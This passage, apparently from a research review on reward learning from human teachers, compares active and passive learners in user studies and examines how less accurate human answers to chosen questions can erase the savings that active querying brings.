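| Person's time, relative to the passive condition | 1 | 1.6 | 0.46 |

The learner that asked for complete demonstrations did best on all three measures. The interrupting learner also needed less practice than the passive one, but it took up 60% more of the person's time and was not significantly less demanding. Whether asking makes teaching easier therefore depends on the kind of question. The other workload measures, such as frustration, showed no statistically significant differences.

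The passive condition was demanding partly because people had to decide what to demonstrate, which they don't have to do when the learner chooses the starting positions. Nine people tried to spread their starting positions evenly, two picked them at random, and three began evenly and later switched to random positions. Only four looked for critical positions, such as those with several equally good routes to the goal.

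The differences in practice steps are harder to interpret, because the three learners also used different learning algorithms. The active learner might have needed less practice than the passive one even with the same demonstrations. This affects the comparison of workload less, but all the participants had some experience of machine learning, and people without it might find either role harder.

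The study also avoided the problem of demonstrations starting in the wrong place, because the program could put the point exactly at the position the learner requested. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that people may not start exactly there, and suggest that a learner should account for how likely it is to get the demonstration it requests.

Other evidence from people is limited. In the study with the robot arm and the coffee cup, asking people for more demonstrations helped only when the robot named the feature they had neglected. When Zhou and Bıyık trained their learners on comparisons from many real people, none of the methods predicted the answers well.

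### What if people answer the chosen questions less well?

Almost all the simulated teachers above make mistakes in the way the learner expects, and the learner usually knows how often. Their reliability depends only on how much the options differ in value, so they answer a strange question as well as a familiar one if the difference in value is the same. People may not be like this, and an active learner is more likely than a passive one to ask strange questions because it looks for situations it has not seen before.

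Cui and Niekum argue that people are not used to judging which action is best in a single situation without context. As partial support for asking people to label behaviour instead of demonstrating it, they cite a 2012 study by Cakmak and Thomaz on robots that ask good questions. They also chose not to build the most informative path one step at a time, because such a path might wander back and forth and be hard for people to judge. Their learner considers only paths that would be optimal under some plausible reward, which in theory gives up some information but produces questions that make more sense to a person.

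Choosing questions stops being worthwhile if it makes the answers too much worse. The number of answers needed is roughly proportional to 1/(p − ½)², where p is the probability of a correct answer. Assuming people answer random questions correctly 88% of the time, the table gives a rough estimate of how accurate their answers to the chosen questions must be for the learner to need fewer of them.

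| Experiment | Random questions needed for each chosen one | Accuracy at which the saving disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Park and Collins, information gain | 1.7 | 79% |
| Park and Collins, boundary lookahead | 2.3 | 75% |
| Brown and colleagues, grid with a barrier | 3.45 | 71% |

A drop from 88% to 75% is quite plausible. Park and Collins's simulated users were wrong on 24% of their closest comparisons, only because the options were nearly equal. Their results already include the extra mistakes caused by asking about close options, but not any caused by asking about unfamiliar ones.

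These figures also depend on the learner knowing how reliable the answers are. If it expects 88% of them to be correct and only 75% are, it will become confident too quickly and may stop with the wrong reward, like the learner that assumed β = 2 when the walker's true β was 0.5.

A learner could reduce this risk by estimating a separate β for each kind of question, using a few questions whose right answers it already knows. Information gain would then favour questions that people answer well. To find out how much this matters, researchers would have to ask the same people both random and chosen questions, train the same learner on each set of answers, and measure how often the answers were wrong. Hou and colleagues used the same people in every condition but not the same learning algorithm, and they did not report how good the individual demonstrations were.
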